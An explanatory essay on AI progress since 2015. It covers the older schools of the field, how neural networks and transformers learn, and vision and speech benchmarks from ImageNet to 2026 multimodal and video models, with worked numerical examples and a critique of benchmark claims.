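# Gains in AI perception, learning and decision making since 2015, and whether they mark a shift in the field

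## What was AI like around 2015, and what would count as a shift?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that deals with machines able to perceive, learn, reason and make decisions. The field dates from a summer workshop at Dartmouth in 1956. Around 2015 its best-known systems each did one thing, such as labelling photographs or playing a particular game. A decade later a single model could handle images, text, software and long tasks. Researchers disagree about whether those ten years were a break with everything before or a continuation of trends already under way.

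### The schools

AI in 2015 was more a set of schools, each with its own methods, than a single discipline. In *The Five Tribes of Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos (2015) described five "tribes" within machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve by using data. He identified a master algorithm for each tribe and argued that the field needed one algorithm that combined them all.

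Symbolic AI dominated the field until the 1990s. Its practitioners write down facts and rules by hand, and a program uses logic to draw conclusions from them. In an example from *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015), a program is given the entries that Lassie is a dog, that dogs are mammals and that mammals are furry, and can conclude that Lassie is furry. Exceptions, such as penguins to the rule that birds fly, need their own entries.

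The neural school builds networks of simple numerical units and learns the strength of the connections between them from data. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton write in *Deep Learning for AI* that symbolic AI researchers saw intelligence as essentially step-by-step reasoning, while neural researchers saw it as essentially the learning of useful internal representations.

In the probabilistic school, a program assigns a probability to everything it is uncertain about and revises those probabilities as data arrive. Suppose a program must decide which of four subtypes of leukaemia a patient has, and starts by giving each a 25% chance. If the patient's gene pattern is three times as common in one subtype as in each of the others, the probability of that subtype rises to 3 / (3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50%. Ghahramani (2015) wrote in *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence* that this approach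 had only recently become mainstream, and that researchers still disagreed about how much it mattered to represent uncertainty fully. Most of the neural networks breaking records at the time did not represent it fully.

Evolutionary computation keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one for fitness, and breeds the next generation from the better ones through random mutation and recombination. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, cite an antenna for NASA's ST5 spacecraft, which became the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The algorithm tried thousands of designs, many with shapes a human expert probably wouldn't have drawn.

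Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, defines it by the problem it addresses, which is how an agent can learn to behave in a changing environment. That makes it an odd member of this list, because a researcher can attack the problem with a neural network, a table of probabilities or an evolving population.

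### How a neural network learns

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The most popular function in 2015 left positive sums unchanged and turned negative ones into zero. A unit with two inputs can act as a crude detector of one kind of edge if the inputs are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels and the weights are +1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. When the left brightness is 0.9 and the right is 0.2, the unit outputs 0.7. It outputs 0 when the pixels are equally bright or the left one is darker.

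Deep learning means learning with many layers, where later layers build on earlier ones. In a network for photographs, the first layer typically detects edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, and later layers detect parts of objects and then whole objects (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015, *Deep learning*). Engineers used to design such features by hand, but deep networks learn them during training.

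Training works by gradient descent. A program compares the network's output with the correct answer and computes an error $E$. For each weight $w$ it then works out how $E$ would change if the weight rose slightly, and it moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The smallest possible network has one weight, $w$. Suppose it predicts a taxi fare as $w$ times the distance, and $w$ starts at 1. For a 2-kilometre ride that cost $6, it predicts $2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, which is negative, so a larger weight would reduce the error. With $\eta = 0.05$, the weight rises to 1.8 and the squared error falls to 5.76. The next step raises the weight to 2.28 and reduces the error to about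 2.07, and further steps approach the right weight, 3.

A typical deep-learning system in 2015 might have had hundreds of millions of weights and been trained on as many labelled examples. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule from calculus, keeps the arithmetic manageable. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to that error.

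### Rewards and benchmarks

The taxi network's outputs could be compared with correct answers during training. Reinforcement learning provides only a reward, which often comes late. A cleaning robot, for example, might have to take the correct turn at two junctions to reach its charger, and receive a reward only on arrival. At first it turns at random. After a lucky run, training makes the final turn more likely. Reaching the second junction now tends to lead to a reward, so training on later runs also makes the turn that leads there more likely. The robot still has to try other turns sometimes, or it will never find a shorter route.

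Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A network named AlexNet became famous in 2012 for its results on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A much smaller benchmark might consist of 1,000 photographs of dogs and wolves that were not used in training. A program that labels 940 of them correctly scores 94%. That score measures performance on pictures like those in the set. If every wolf in the set stands in snow, a program can do well by detecting snow.

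The names of language tests can hide this limit, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). By 2021 the best programs outscored people on the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", but Mitchell objects that it tests only a very limited version of general language understanding.

### What worked and what did not

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, gives a fair picture of AI at the time. Its seventeen panel members, who began work in 2015 at Stanford University's invitation, cited speech recognition on phones and in kitchens, and a machine that had beaten the champion of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They called such technologies "highly tailored to particular tasks". Each application typically took years of specialised research, and the panel knew of no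 "general purpose" AI.

Davis and Marcus collected examples of mistakes made by AI programs. Google Translate correctly rendered "The electrician is working" into German with the verb for labouring, and "The telephone is working" with the verb for functioning. But when they gave it "The electrician who came to fix the telephone is working", the German sentence described an electrician who was functioning properly. The program had relied on which words tend to occur near each other, and the longer sentence separated "electrician" from "working". Programs also could not reliably date the events in a news story. Davis and Marcus thought it would be very hard to build a robot waiter that would notice a cockroach in the glass and not pour the wine.

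The Stanford panel was cautious enough to reject talk of superhuman robots, but it still expected too much of self-driving vehicles, writing that "autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace". Several carmakers had predicted self-driving cars for 2020. Mitchell noted in 2021 that the predictions for 2020 had all failed.

### Earlier springs and winters

Failed forecasts of this sort go back to the beginning of the field. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself" and be conscious. Two years later Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

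The simplest perceptron activates when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold $\theta$. No choice of weights lets it detect that exactly one of two light switches is on. It must stay inactive when both switches are off and the sum is 0, so $\theta$ must be at least 0. It must activate when either switch alone is on, so $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$. But then $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$ as well, so it wrongly activates when both are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out limits of this kind in a 1969 book. In 1973 the Lighthill report gave the British government a very negative assessment of AI's prospects, and a US Defense Department study was equally bleak. Funding fell sharply in both countries, in what people later called the first AI winter.

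Funding returned in the 1980s, largely for expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by human specialists. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, and the United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. But human experts rely on a great deal of common sense that they never think to write down, so the programs failed in situations nobody had foreseen. A second AI winter began at the end of the decade. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

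*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) argues that these disappointments came partly from formal limits, not just poor execution. It separates what a model can represent, what it can learn from a finite number of examples, and what training can find with a practical amount of calculation. The distinction is useful because researchers have also been too pessimistic. Networks with several layers can represent the two-switch rule, but in the late 1990s most of the machine-learning community gave up on them, believing that gradient descent would get stuck at poor settings of the weights. LeCun and colleagues reported that this is rarely a problem in large networks. This history is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of failure as well as announcements of a turning point.

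### Three meanings of "shift"

By January 2015 optimism about AI had returned, along with concern about the field's direction. That month the Future of Life Institute published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and useful as well as more capable. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, the first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. Thousands more people signed later. The full list includes the neural network researchers Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the founders of DeepMind, and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

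The signatories saw much integration and "cross-fertilization" between AI and neighbouring fields such as statistics, control theory and neuroscience, which they credited to probabilistic and statistical methods. The letter does not mention neural networks. They also listed successes in "component tasks" such as speech recognition, image classification and machine translation, and described progress as steady.

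A companion paper of the same title, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), repeats these claims and adds that some researchers had a long-term goal of building systems that learn "with human-like breadth" and outperform people at most cognitive tasks. According to the paper, estimates of the chance of success varied widely, but few researchers would confidently call it negligible. Both documents argue for safety research and don't measure progress, but they show that leading researchers already thought the fields were mixing.

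A "shift" in AI can mean three separate things. It can mean a step change in ability, which is a rise well above what the earlier trend predicted. Fast growth along the old trend does not qualify. It can mean a change of methods, where researchers build systems in a new way. Or it can mean a move toward generality, where one system comes to handle more kinds of task. The furthest point of such a move would be general intelligence, roughly the ability to do or learn the full range of mental tasks that people can.

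Each of these can happen without the others. For example, a company's speech recogniser might get 20% of words wrong one year, 19% the next and 18% the year after.

- The engineers train the same design on ten times as many recordings, and the error drops to 9%. Ability has jumped. The method is the old one, and the program still does nothing but transcribe speech.
- The engineers replace their old statistical design with a neural network, and the error drops to 17%, just as the trend predicted. Only the method has changed.
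- The engineers use familiar methods to build one program that transcribes, translates and captions photographs, each about as well as a separate program did before. Only the direction has changed.

Real cases are less clear-cut. Watson, the IBM program that won at *Jeopardy!*, achieved a striking result without much generality. It relied mostly on techniques of the kind found in web search engines, and Davis and Marcus saw no evidence that it offered a general solution to common sense. Whether its win was also a jump depends on how fast earlier question-answering programs had been improving. In machine translation, the method changed without a jump. In 2015 Ghahramani described a neural network with 384 million parameters that translated between English and French at a "near-state-of-the-art" level, which means it had almost matched the best existing systems.

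People most often go wrong by treating a jump in ability as progress towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and Mitchell finds it in the reception of the chess computer Deep Blue, of Watson and of the language model GPT-3. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Some narrow gains may still lead towards general intelligence, but we cannot identify them from higher scores on one task. Better evidence is how many kinds of task a single system handles and how much new engineering the next kind requires. The systems that the Stanford panel surveyed needed years of work to handle another kind of task.

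## How well do machines see and hear?

Vision was among the first abilities to improve sharply with deep learning, and much of the early evidence comes from the ImageNet challenge, a contest held every year from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels such as "goldfish" or "Border collie", and the organisers scored it on other photographs.

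### From pixels to a label

From 2012 onwards, every winner used convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. For example, sliding the two-pixel edge detector described earlier, with weights of +1 and −1, along four pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 gives outputs of 0, 0.7 and 0. These outputs form a map of where the edges are. In practice, such a detector, called a filter, covers a small square of pixels in three colours.

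Reusing weights makes a network much smaller. The first layer of AlexNet, the 2012 winner, had 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels, and used about 35,000 weights in total. A single unit connected to every pixel of the 224 × 224 image would have needed about 150,000. Reuse also means that a filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere else in the picture.

Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier ones. Between some of the layers, a pooling step keeps only the strongest output in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps and makes exact positions matter less. The last layer gives each label a score $s$, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

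$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If there were only three labels, with scores of 3 for wolf, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%.

AlexNet had eight layers of weights, and by 2014 the best networks had around twenty. Adding still more layers made them worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft found that a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on the pictures they had trained on. The deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and had its extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but gradient descent did not find a solution that good.

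Their remedy was to add the input of each small block of layers to its output:

$$\text{output} = F(x) + x$$

The layers now have to learn only the difference, $F(x)$. If the best thing a block can do is leave its input unchanged, an ordinary block has to find weights that reproduce every value exactly, whereas a residual block can set its weights to zero, so an input of 0.7 comes out as 0 + 0.7.

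The shortcut also helps backpropagation, which multiplies the error signal by the slope of each block. If 100 blocks each had a slope of 0.9, the signal would shrink to about 0.00003 of its original size. The slope of $F(x) + x$ is $F'(x) + 1$, so a block that changes its input very little passes the signal on almost intact. Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that shrinking signals had caused the original problem, since their ordinary networks already used another technique to prevent them. The shortcuts worked, whatever the exact reason, and the deepest version of their network, ResNet, had 152 layers.

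### The ImageNet results

The contest's main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses was the correct label.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and the University of Illinois | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% (15.3% with extra data) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% |

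AlexNet's error rate in the 2012 ImageNet contest is reported as both 16.4% and 15.3%, and both figures are correct. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, got 16.4% by averaging five networks trained only on the contest's photographs, and 15.3% by adding two networks first trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 15 million. People quote the lower figure more often, but 16.4% is the fairer comparison with entrants who used only the supplied data. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2%. Whether AlexNet's improvement was a discontinuity depends on how one measures the earlier trend, but the method clearly changed, since almost every team used convolutional networks by 2014.

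ResNet's 3.6% is lower than the 5.1% that people often cite as human error on the same task, but that 5.1% comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues (2015) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that one of them practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500, with the full list of labels and some example pictures on the screen. A second annotator, who practised on only 100, got 12.0% of a smaller sample wrong.

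Many of the first annotator's mistakes came from limited knowledge of the labels rather than poor eyesight. More than a third involved fine distinctions within groups such as dogs, for which ImageNet has over a hundred labels. About a quarter happened because the annotator hadn't realised that the right label was on the list. GoogLeNet, the network in the comparison, rarely confused breeds but had more trouble with small or thin objects and with photographs altered by filters.

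So the comparison supports the fairly modest claim that by 2015 a network could match a practised person at choosing among 1,000 labels for photographs from one source. Even the restriction to one source matters. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the original procedure, and the accuracy of existing networks fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on them.

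### Speech recognition

Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate. They count the words that a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and divide by the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "turn the kitchen lights off" and the program writes "turn kitchen lights of", it has left out one word and got another wrong, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%.

The best-known test was Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft sent the test calls to a professional transcription service, where one person typed out each call and another corrected it. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reported error rates of 5.9% for the transcribers and 5.8% for Microsoft's program. On calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.3% and 11.0%.

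That result depended on how careful the transcribers were. Saon and colleagues at IBM repeated the exercise in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), and their best transcriber got 5.1% wrong on the first kind of call and 6.8% on the second. IBM's program got 5.5% and 10.3% wrong. Careful listeners were still well ahead on the second kind, relaxed conversation between people who knew each other.

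The averages also hid differences between speakers. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested five large companies' speech recognisers on interviews. The mean error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

Training on more varied data made speech recognition more accurate on unfamiliar recordings. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the web. On a standard set of audiobook recordings, it did about as well as an earlier network that had been trained on that set. On a dozen other collections, it made 55% fewer errors on average than the earlier network.

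### From fixed labels to open questions

An ImageNet classifier can assign only its 1,000 labels, and adding "electric scooter" means collecting pictures of scooters and training again. CLIP, an OpenAI system, does not have this limit. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. They trained two networks together, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together.

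In each training step CLIP receives a batch of matching pairs. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. The error for image $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

This is softmax again, with captions in place of labels, and $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. Suppose the batch has three captions, where the right one has a similarity of 0.3 and the others have 0.1 and 0, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The right caption then gets a probability of 84%, and the error is about 0.17. Training raises the right caption's similarity and lowers the other two. A second term does the same in the other direction, comparing each caption with all the images. Real batches held 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick out the right caption for each image from among 32,767 wrong ones.

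To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of an electric scooter", and CLIP picks the caption that best fits the image. This is zero-shot use, meaning the model performs a task from an instruction alone, with no examples or further training. CLIP's first guess was right for 76.2% of ImageNet photographs, the same share as for a ResNet trained on ImageNet's own labels. But on sketches of ImageNet objects, CLIP got 60% right and the ResNet 25%. Radford and colleagues noted that CLIP was poor at counting objects, a weakness that later systems share.

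CLIP can only rank captions that somebody supplies, but a multimodal language model writes its own answer. Language models are networks that learn to continue text, which they process in small pieces called tokens, and multimodal ones also process pieces of images. *ResVision* (2026), by the AllSpark team, describes how this works in Alibaba's Qwen3.8. An encoder cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, processes them together and merges each group of four into one token. A diagram of 800 × 800 pixels becomes about 625 tokens, which the language model processes along with the words of the question. Some developers now train on both kinds of token from an early stage. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot built the model of that name by training an earlier one on a mix of about 15 trillion image and text tokens.

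These models do well on questions that an ImageNet classifier could not have attempted. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures. However, *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU without the images, so not all of such a score comes from the pictures.

*FriendBench* (2026) found a similar problem in social perception. People and models judged how familiar two people were with each other. The best models were as accurate as the human raters, but they leaned towards answering "stranger" and, unlike the raters, did not use the visual evidence to improve their judgements.

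### Video models as general vision systems

Many vision problems have a picture as their answer, such as an outline of every object or a route through a maze, and a video generator can draw that picture. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* with Veo 3, a generator from their employer, Google DeepMind. Veo 3 takes a picture and a written instruction and produces an eight-second video that begins with the picture. To find edges, for example, they asked for a video in which the edges became black outlines and the objects faded away.

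Researchers tested the video model Veo 3 on 62 kinds of task, generating twelve videos for each and judging the results by eye. They measured performance on seven more, and analysed 18,384 videos in all. On edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77 and the best specialised program scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement with human annotators. Some of Veo 3's outlines included real edges, such as those in foliage, that the annotators had not traced. On small mazes, it found a valid route within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Both models did worse than random guessing on visual puzzles that involved rotating or reflecting an object.

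The edge score is the best of ten attempts, and someone without the answer would not know which attempt to pick. A language model rewrites each instruction before it reaches Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model, not Veo, probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes. They call the improvement over Veo 2 a "step-change", but a step change has to exceed an earlier trend, and results from two models are too few to establish one.

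The term "zero-shot" needs some care here as well, because Veo 3 had probably learned from a lot of footage that resembled the answer, even though nobody had trained it for the task. It separated objects better when the instruction asked for a green background than when it asked for a white one (0.74 against 0.66 on a measure of overlap). Wiedemer and colleagues suspect that this is because its training videos contained many green screens.

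In a follow-up, *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 was capable of in-context learning, which means improving at a task from examples in the input while the weights stay unchanged. Language models had shown this ability years earlier. The researchers made up a rule for scrambling colours that was very unlikely to be in any model's training data. The new red value is 255 minus the old blue, green stays the same, and the new blue is the old red plus 128, starting again from zero after 255. A pixel with red 200, green 50 and blue 30 becomes 225, 50 and 72. They gave the model the rule in words, along with zero to ten pairs of pictures showing its effect.

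Given only the written rule, the model did about as badly as if it had left the picture untouched. Adding one example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 input layouts tested on still images, and four examples did better than one in 28 of the 32. The wording of the rule never changed, so the examples must have made the difference.

The gains on established vision tasks were real but smaller than they first appeared. One task was to colour each surface in a film clip according to the direction it faces. Omni's average error was 72° without examples, but much of that came from using the wrong colour code. After correcting for this, Hochlehnert and colleagues found an error of 55° with no examples and 47° with one, and further examples made almost no difference. Specialised programs have errors of 13° to 25° on similar benchmarks. On mazes and physical puzzles, extra examples sometimes made results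 worse because the model mixed up elements from different scenes.

The researchers acknowledge that these models "do not yet rival" programs built for such tasks. The models are expensive, too. Omni costs almost $10 per minute of video, and Seedance 2.5, a ByteDance model the researchers also tested, costs several times that. Like Omni, Seedance improved with examples on most tasks, which is useful evidence because the other results all come from Google researchers testing Google's products.

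The kind of work needed to set up a new vision task has changed. In 2015 it usually meant labelling new data and training again. With a video model, it can mean writing a paragraph of instructions and giving one example, although the results are worse than those of a model trained for the task.

### Tests of simple seeing

The same generality makes some of the remaining failures surprising. Chen and colleagues collected 388 questions that need almost no knowledge, such as finding the one shape that differs, following a line through a tangle or counting blocks in a stack. They drew the question types from textbooks for children under twelve and standard tests of visual development, and two experts had to agree on each answer. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, about 20 points behind six-year-olds in a pilot study. According to The Decoder's *Even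 the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, two other leading models, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 34.4% and 14.2%. On counting three-dimensional blocks, no model scored above 20.5%, while people got everything right.

Those scores are already out of date. By September 2026, Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* listed BabyVision scores for newer models: 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3 itself. The adult score is only a few points higher. However, the newer models could run Python code, which can crop, enlarge and measure parts of a picture, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better vision. The questions had also been public since January, and BabyVision's creators had gathered 1,400 training examples by the same method, so developers could have trained on similar material. Even so, people can use models with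 code tools, and such models now answer most of the test correctly.

Harder collections have replaced it. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,876 questions across 21 visual abilities. It includes only questions that three adults, working separately, each answered correctly within 60 seconds and that cannot be answered from the text alone. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6%, and none solved more than 36 of the 131 counting questions (27.5%).

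Su and colleagues removed questions that models already found easy, so these figures do not estimate how often models fail at everyday seeing. A model that answers 950 of 1,000 simple questions correctly scores 95%, but the same model would score 50% if 900 of those 950 questions were removed. Su and colleagues do not report how many questions they removed this way or which models they used to choose them. The scoring rule, however, raises scores, because a model gets credit if any of three attempts is right. A model with an independent one-in-three chance of being right on each attempt would score about 70%.

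Some items may also be harder for people than they should be. In one published example, the task is to count the rings exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. Few people would find that easy to do within a minute, and the benchmark's rules exclude questions that need extensive counting. The models did badly too, giving totals from 16 to 171.

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on three tests of basic visual skills show how much results depend on the choice of questions. It got 88.9% on BabyVision with Python and 37.2% on HumanSightBench. Its 59.7% on PerceptionBench was the top score on the leaderboard in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026). For counting alone, it got 62.4% on PerceptionBench and 10.7% on HumanSightBench. None of these scores measures the gap between machine and human vision, because that would require questions drawn from ordinary life without regard to what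 models find hard.

One picture in HumanSightBench has a speech bubble containing the meaningless word "cirto". Four leading models each tried three times to read it, and all twelve answers were "grito", Spanish for "shout". The models gave the word that would make sense there and ignored the letters. In another picture, a fox's head faces the viewer while its eyes look left, and the models answered all twelve times that it was looking at the viewer.

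Counting errors seem to have a different cause, at least in part. In *ResVision*, a model counted three white stripes in a photograph of a shoe that had four. The stripes covered only two image tokens. When the researchers enlarged the photograph fourfold, the stripes covered eight tokens and the model counted correctly. They then placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. The language model was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer shapes than tokens, and never when there were more.

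A simple classifier could still read the correct number from the same tokens every time, so the encoder had captured the information and the language model had failed to use it. The model's attention advanced about one token for each number it counted, and when a strip had more shapes than tokens, the attention got stuck near the end. This explains one kind of failure in one model. Choosing a better image size in advance raised average scores on 29 benchmarks by only 0.7 to 2.7 points, so most errors must have other causes.

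Newer models are improving on many of these skills, but unevenly. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 84% of the line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench, compared with 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both were far worse at counting. Recognising what a picture shows is now the easier part for these systems, and they remain least reliable when missing one detail changes the answer.

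## How did learning change from single tasks to broad pre-training?

In 2015 a new language task, like a new vision task, usually meant labelling more data and training another network. A network that could tell positive film reviews from negative ones could not answer questions about the film. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) called such systems "narrow experts". They suspected that training on one task with one kind of data was a major reason systems failed on inputs slightly different from their training examples.

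The two most ambitious attempts to train a single network on many labelled tasks had combined only 10 and 17 tasks. A network typically needed hundreds or thousands of examples to learn one task well. By the same logic, it might need hundreds or thousands of tasks to learn how to handle tasks in general, and Radford and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to build that many datasets. They relied instead on pre-training, which means training a model on a large and varied body of data before giving it any particular task.

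### Learning from unlabelled text

Training a language model to predict the next token needs no labels, because the text already contains the right answer. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. A page of 1,000 tokens supplies 999 training questions. The training error, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

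$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

Suppose the text is "The capital of Hungary is Budapest". A model that gives "Budapest" a probability of 25% has an error of −log 0.25, or about 1.39, on that word. If training raises the probability to 50%, the error falls to 0.69.

To predict text well, a model needs grammar, facts and sometimes a skill such as translation. One web page in the training data of Radford and colleagues quotes a speaker who dislikes the word "perfume" and finds the French word, "parfum", somewhat better. A model can reliably predict "parfum" there only if it can translate. Radford and colleagues argued that any task someone can write out as text, such as an instruction followed by an English sentence and its French translation, is part of the general problem of predicting text. A perfect predictor could therefore do any such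 task.

It was less clear that training would get anywhere near that point. In early small-scale experiments, models did learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than from labelled examples. The advantage was the web's nearly unlimited supply of text.

### The transformer

Many earlier language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. The best-known kind is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). A name that appeared 300 tokens ago can help such a network only if it is still in the summary after 300 updates. Training is also slow, because the network can't process token 300 until it has finished token 299, and graphics chips are fast only when they do many calculations at once.

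The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), has no running summary. Each token collects information directly from other tokens through an operation called attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

In the phrase "steep river bank", the word "river" shows that "bank" doesn't mean a company. If each word is one token, the network uses the numbers that represent each word to calculate three new lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. The query describes what information would be useful for that word, the key describes what information the word offers, and the value is the information itself. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of these lists with one row per word, and $d$ is the length of a query or key.

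Suppose the query for "bank" is (1, 1, 2, 0) and the key for "river" is (0, 2, 1, 0). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives a score of 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. Suppose the same calculation gives 0 for "steep" and 2 for "bank" itself. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is 4, changes the scores to 0 for "steep", 2 for "river" and 1 for "bank". Softmax converts these into weights of 9%, 67% and 24%, respectively.

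The output for "bank" is the average of the three values with those weights. If the first number in a value stood for water and the second for slope, the values might be (0, 1) for "steep", (1, 0) for "river" and (0.5, 0.5) for "bank". The average is (0.79, 0.21), so the network represents this "bank" as mostly related to water. In a real network the numbers have no such clear meanings, and training sets the network weights that produce them.

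Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps scores from growing with the length of the lists. Without it, lists of 64 entries of typical size 1 would often give scores of 8 or −8, and softmax would give almost all the weight to one word. The slopes would then be close to zero, so gradient descent would hardly change anything.

In a model that predicts the next token, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because the later ones include the one being predicted. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, then passes every token through a small feedforward network. Each of these two steps adds its output to its input, as ResNet does. During training, chips process all the tokens of a passage at once, which made it practical to train much larger models on much more text.

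### From fine-tuning to a few examples

OpenAI's first GPT model still needed labelled data for each task. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pre-trained a transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on labelled examples of one task. To make it judge whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two sentences with a marker and added a single output layer that gave a probability to each possible answer.

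Three passes through the labelled data were enough to train the model for most tasks. It beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tasks. On one of these, choosing the right ending for a short story, it scored 86.5%, compared with the previous best of 77.6%. It did worse than an earlier system on a dataset with only 2,490 examples.

Later that year, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented a Google model that learned by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. After fine-tuning, it scored 80.5% on the language benchmark GLUE, 7.7 points above the previous record. Researchers could now reuse the same compute-intensive pre-training across tasks, but they still needed a labelled dataset and a separate fine-tuned model for each task.

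GPT-2, released in 2019, did not need the labelled data. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and it learned from about 8 million web pages. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. That matched or beat three of four earlier systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) fairly called its reading comprehension "rudimentary", since the best fine-tuned systems scored more than 35 points higher.

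GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger again, with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it with no examples of a task, with one, and with as many as fitted into its input, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA it scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with many. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy was 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. With many examples, it was more accurate than fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up.

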